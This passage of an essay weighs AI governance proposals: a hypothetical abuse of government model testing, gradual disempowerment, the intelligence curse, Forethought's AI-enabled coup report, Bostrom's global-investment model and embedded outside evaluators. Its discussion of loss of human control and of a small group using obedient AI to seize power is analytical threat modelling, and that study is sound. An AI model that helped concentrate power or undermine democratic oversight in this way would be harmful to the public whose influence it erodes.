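An author's position on taxes is more revealing. Amodei proposed no taxes in 2024 but made them his main remedy after deciding that philanthropy was not enough. OpenAI's 2026 paper proposes higher capital gains taxes but doesn't specify who would pay into the public wealth fund.

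### One safety test under two governments

A policy's effect can also depend on who controls it. Suppose a law requires developers to submit their most capable models for testing and lets the government block any that pose an unacceptable risk, much as Amodei proposes. A company submits a model that it expects to earn $50 million a day.

Under an impartial regulator, testers find that the model gives a novice usable help making a dangerous virus. The regulator blocks the release and tells the company which tests the model failed. The company spends five weeks improving the safeguards, the model passes, and customers get a safer product. The delay costs the company $1.75 billion, but its rivals have to pass the same tests.

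Now suppose the company has refused to let the interior ministry use its models to identify protesters. Officials announce that they found a serious weakness during testing, classify the details and ask for more work without saying what would satisfy them. A rival that hasn't objected to the ministry's plans releases a model with the same weakness on time. Each week of delay costs the first company $350 million. After a month it drops its objection, and the officials conclude that the weakness is no longer serious. They never formally blocked the model, so a court has no decision to review.

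These two cases look almost the same to the public, because in both a model is released a few weeks late for safety reasons. The government's order to withdraw Anthropic's models in June 2026 was hard to judge for a similar reason. Several safeguards would make the law harder to abuse, though each has a drawback.

| Safeguard | What officials could no longer do | Cost when the regulator is impartial |
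|---|---|---|
| Published standards, fixed before testing | Invent a standard for one company | A slower response to dangers nobody foresaw |
| The same tests for all models above a threshold | Let a favoured rival skip a test | More work for the testers |
| A deadline for each decision | Delay a model indefinitely | Testers may miss something in a hurry |
| Written reasons and quick review by a judge who can see secret evidence | Use secrecy to avoid scrutiny | Some delay and a risk of leaks |
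| Testers whom officials cannot dismiss | Order a bad result | A poor tester is harder to replace |

The deadline and the written reasons work best together. With a 30-day limit, the company could lose at most $1.5 billion if officials didn't respond, and officials who wanted a longer delay would have to issue a decision that a judge could examine. A deadline that allowed release by default would be risky, though, because a developer could give the testers too much paperwork to finish and wait for the time to run out. A better rule might let a judge extend the deadline when the testers show that they need more time.

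A government determined to punish the company could still cancel its contracts or ignore the court. The safeguards would make such pressure more visible, which helps only if legislators or voters are willing to respond.

### Starting from self-interest

Some researchers begin by asking what governments and companies would do if they looked after themselves. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control even if no AI system ever tried to seize it. Their argument has these main steps:

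1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought.
2. If AI replaces human work, institutions have less need to keep people well, and people have less power to influence them.
3. AI may also pursue harmful incentives that already exist, such as making media addictive, more effectively than people do.
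4. Problems spread from one system to another. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying against rules that would slow it.
5. Eventually people can no longer command enough resources or influence to protect themselves.

The present arrangement depends heavily on work. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending, which people fund mainly from their earnings, makes up about 70% of the economy.

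This argument raises a problem for visions that replace generosity with taxes. If wages disappeared and the state paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state for money, and the state would no longer depend on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state. Altman's 2021 fund and the income support Amodei proposed in 2026 both have this weakness, because a later government could cut the payments after citizens had lost much of their power to object.

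The last step, in which people permanently lose their influence, is the hardest to establish. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the scenario includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. He thinks conflict and organised resistance would change the course of events. He expects that anticipation of advanced AI alone could cause a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity".

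Kulveit and colleagues had already considered whether people would notice and resist. They reply that companies and countries that held back would lose out to competitors, and that a state with advanced AI could predict and stop protests. This reply is good for the late stages but weaker for the early ones, when governments still need human soldiers, officials and taxpayers. Jedlička makes the outcome look less certain, though resistance could also fail, or give a frightened government a reason to automate its police sooner.

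Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion by studying states that depend on oil and minerals. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people produce taxes and profits or can threaten those in power. A government with enough oil money needs its citizens less, and many such governments neglect them. AI could give governments and companies an income without workers, so they would have less reason to pay wages or fund schools and health care.

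Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies approached oil's share in those two countries, the intelligence curse would be beginning.

Their argument is weakest where it moves from incentives to outcomes, as their own examples show. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, Oman reduced child deaths from 159 to 9 per thousand births. Infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Norway, meanwhile, has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in its oil fund.

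Drago and Laine reply that Norway was already a stable democracy with an effective civil service when it found oil. In Oman, the threat of revolt pushed the rulers to build a welfare state, and AI surveillance could remove that threat. Drago and Laine accept that incentives aren't absolute but think incentives prevail in the long run. The Norwegian example also supports passing a law to share AI wealth before that wealth exists.

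They recommend technology that protects against catastrophes, AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, and stronger democratic institutions. But by their own reasoning, companies will replace workers whenever that is cheaper, so somebody has to make the alternative profitable. For the protective technology, they want government programmes like Operation Warp Speed, which accelerated Covid vaccines in the United States. Their plan too depends on a government that acts well, at least until the new technology is in place.

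Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups is about a faster loss of control. It claims that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power without much human help, which is close to Amodei's worry about too few "fingers on the button". The least certain step is that the AI would be both capable and obedient enough to replace human helpers. Other people's AI might help defend against a coup, but much less so if the group had far stronger systems than everyone else.

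### Policies that need less goodwill

Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Several recent policies would at least reduce how much the public has to trust a single company or government.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes letting people and governments around the world buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. The host government would regulate safety but promise not to nationalise the companies or impose confiscatory taxes. Rival countries would then have a financial reason to want the companies to succeed, and rich investors everywhere would have a reason to oppose any seizure of them. Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" and says he does not hold it with great conviction.

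Bostrom defends his model's fairness with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. If a fraction *p* of the world shares something equally and everyone else has none, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so a nationalised American project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake. Bostrom estimates that global share ownership scores 0.90 to 0.92, so his model is more equal by this measure. Most people would still own little or nothing, though, and he accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence.

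Ownership could also be spread much more widely than control. In one version of the model, ordinary shares carry one vote each and a special class carries 1,000. A founder who held one special share for every 999 ordinary shares held by others would own 0.1% of the company and outvote everyone else combined. Bostrom says the numbers are illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely too, but the model does not guarantee this.

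The model depends most on the host government keeping its promise. Bostrom expects the government to be strongly tempted to meddle with a successful AGI company, and it could readily use national security as an excuse. One protection he suggests is to give several foreign countries keys to the company's datacenters. The datacenters would stop working unless enough of those countries kept sending approval. This would deter a seizure, but it could also let foreign governments interfere with a legitimate safety decision.

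*Open global investment comparisons and critique* reports the objection that even the United States may be unable to credibly promise not to seize companies. Bostrom replies that this affects how likely the model is, not how desirable, and that strong demand for American bonds suggests investors still trust the country. The withdrawal order of June 2026 showed how quickly Washington could override a developer's plans, though it was not a seizure.

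Goodwill also matters in Bostrom's more extreme scenarios. If AI improves too fast for regulators to keep up, he expects the outcome to depend increasingly on the values and competence of the people in key positions. He mentions taxes and foreign aid as ways to provide for people without shares, but also suggests that one slightly generous investor could give everyone ten solar systems. He admits that such abundance may not arrive.

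Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR had access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The four groups publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and request delays.

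These evaluators have some independence. METR publicly said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how fast AI was accelerating the company's research. But when METR published its own assessment on 5 November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers can't check it. The arrangement also depends on companies continuing to invite evaluators whose findings embarrass them, and the evaluators can't stop a release. A law that guaranteed evaluators access and let an outside judge review redactions would rely less on the companies and more on the government.

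The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. This approach would not rely on developers being good or generous. The bill has not become law. The magazine *Reason* objected in November that it would criminalise today's AI. That month, Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress.

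The bill needs a government that enforces it fairly. If the list of traits is vague, officials who decide which systems have them could put the same pressure on a company as the testers in the earlier example. The bill also needs other countries to hold back, or superintelligence may be developed there instead.

Drago and Laine oppose proposals to pause or centralise AI because these would concentrate authority, which people rarely give up. Their objection applies more strongly to a national project to build superintelligence than to a department that forbids it. The department could abuse its power over companies, but it would not have a superintelligence of its own.

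### When a vision can leave politics out

Authors don't always have to answer these questions. People may be better at deciding what is worth wanting if they aren't also arguing about how to get it. A patients' charity can explain what a cure for dementia would mean to families without proposing a pricing policy. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom asked what people would live for, and he took up who should own AGI companies in a paper a year later. Even Kulveit and colleagues, who worry about control more than most, complain that "we lack a compelling positive vision" of capable AI in a society where humans keep real influence.

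An author can describe an attractive future without discussing who controls the technology. That is no longer enough when the author uses the future to support a policy that gives somebody power. If an author writes that AI could end malaria, readers need only agree that this would be good. If the author adds that developers should therefore not need permission to release their models, readers also have to trust the developers. Amodei's 2024 essay can therefore leave politics out of its medical chapters, but it needs to discuss politics when it argues for military superiority.

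Choosing a future first and settling who controls it later also fails when control is part of what would make that future good. Suleyman envisions an AI companion for everyone, which might know its user better than her friends do. She might reasonably want one that keeps her secrets but not one that reports to her employer, so she can't decide whether she wants it until she knows who else can give it instructions.
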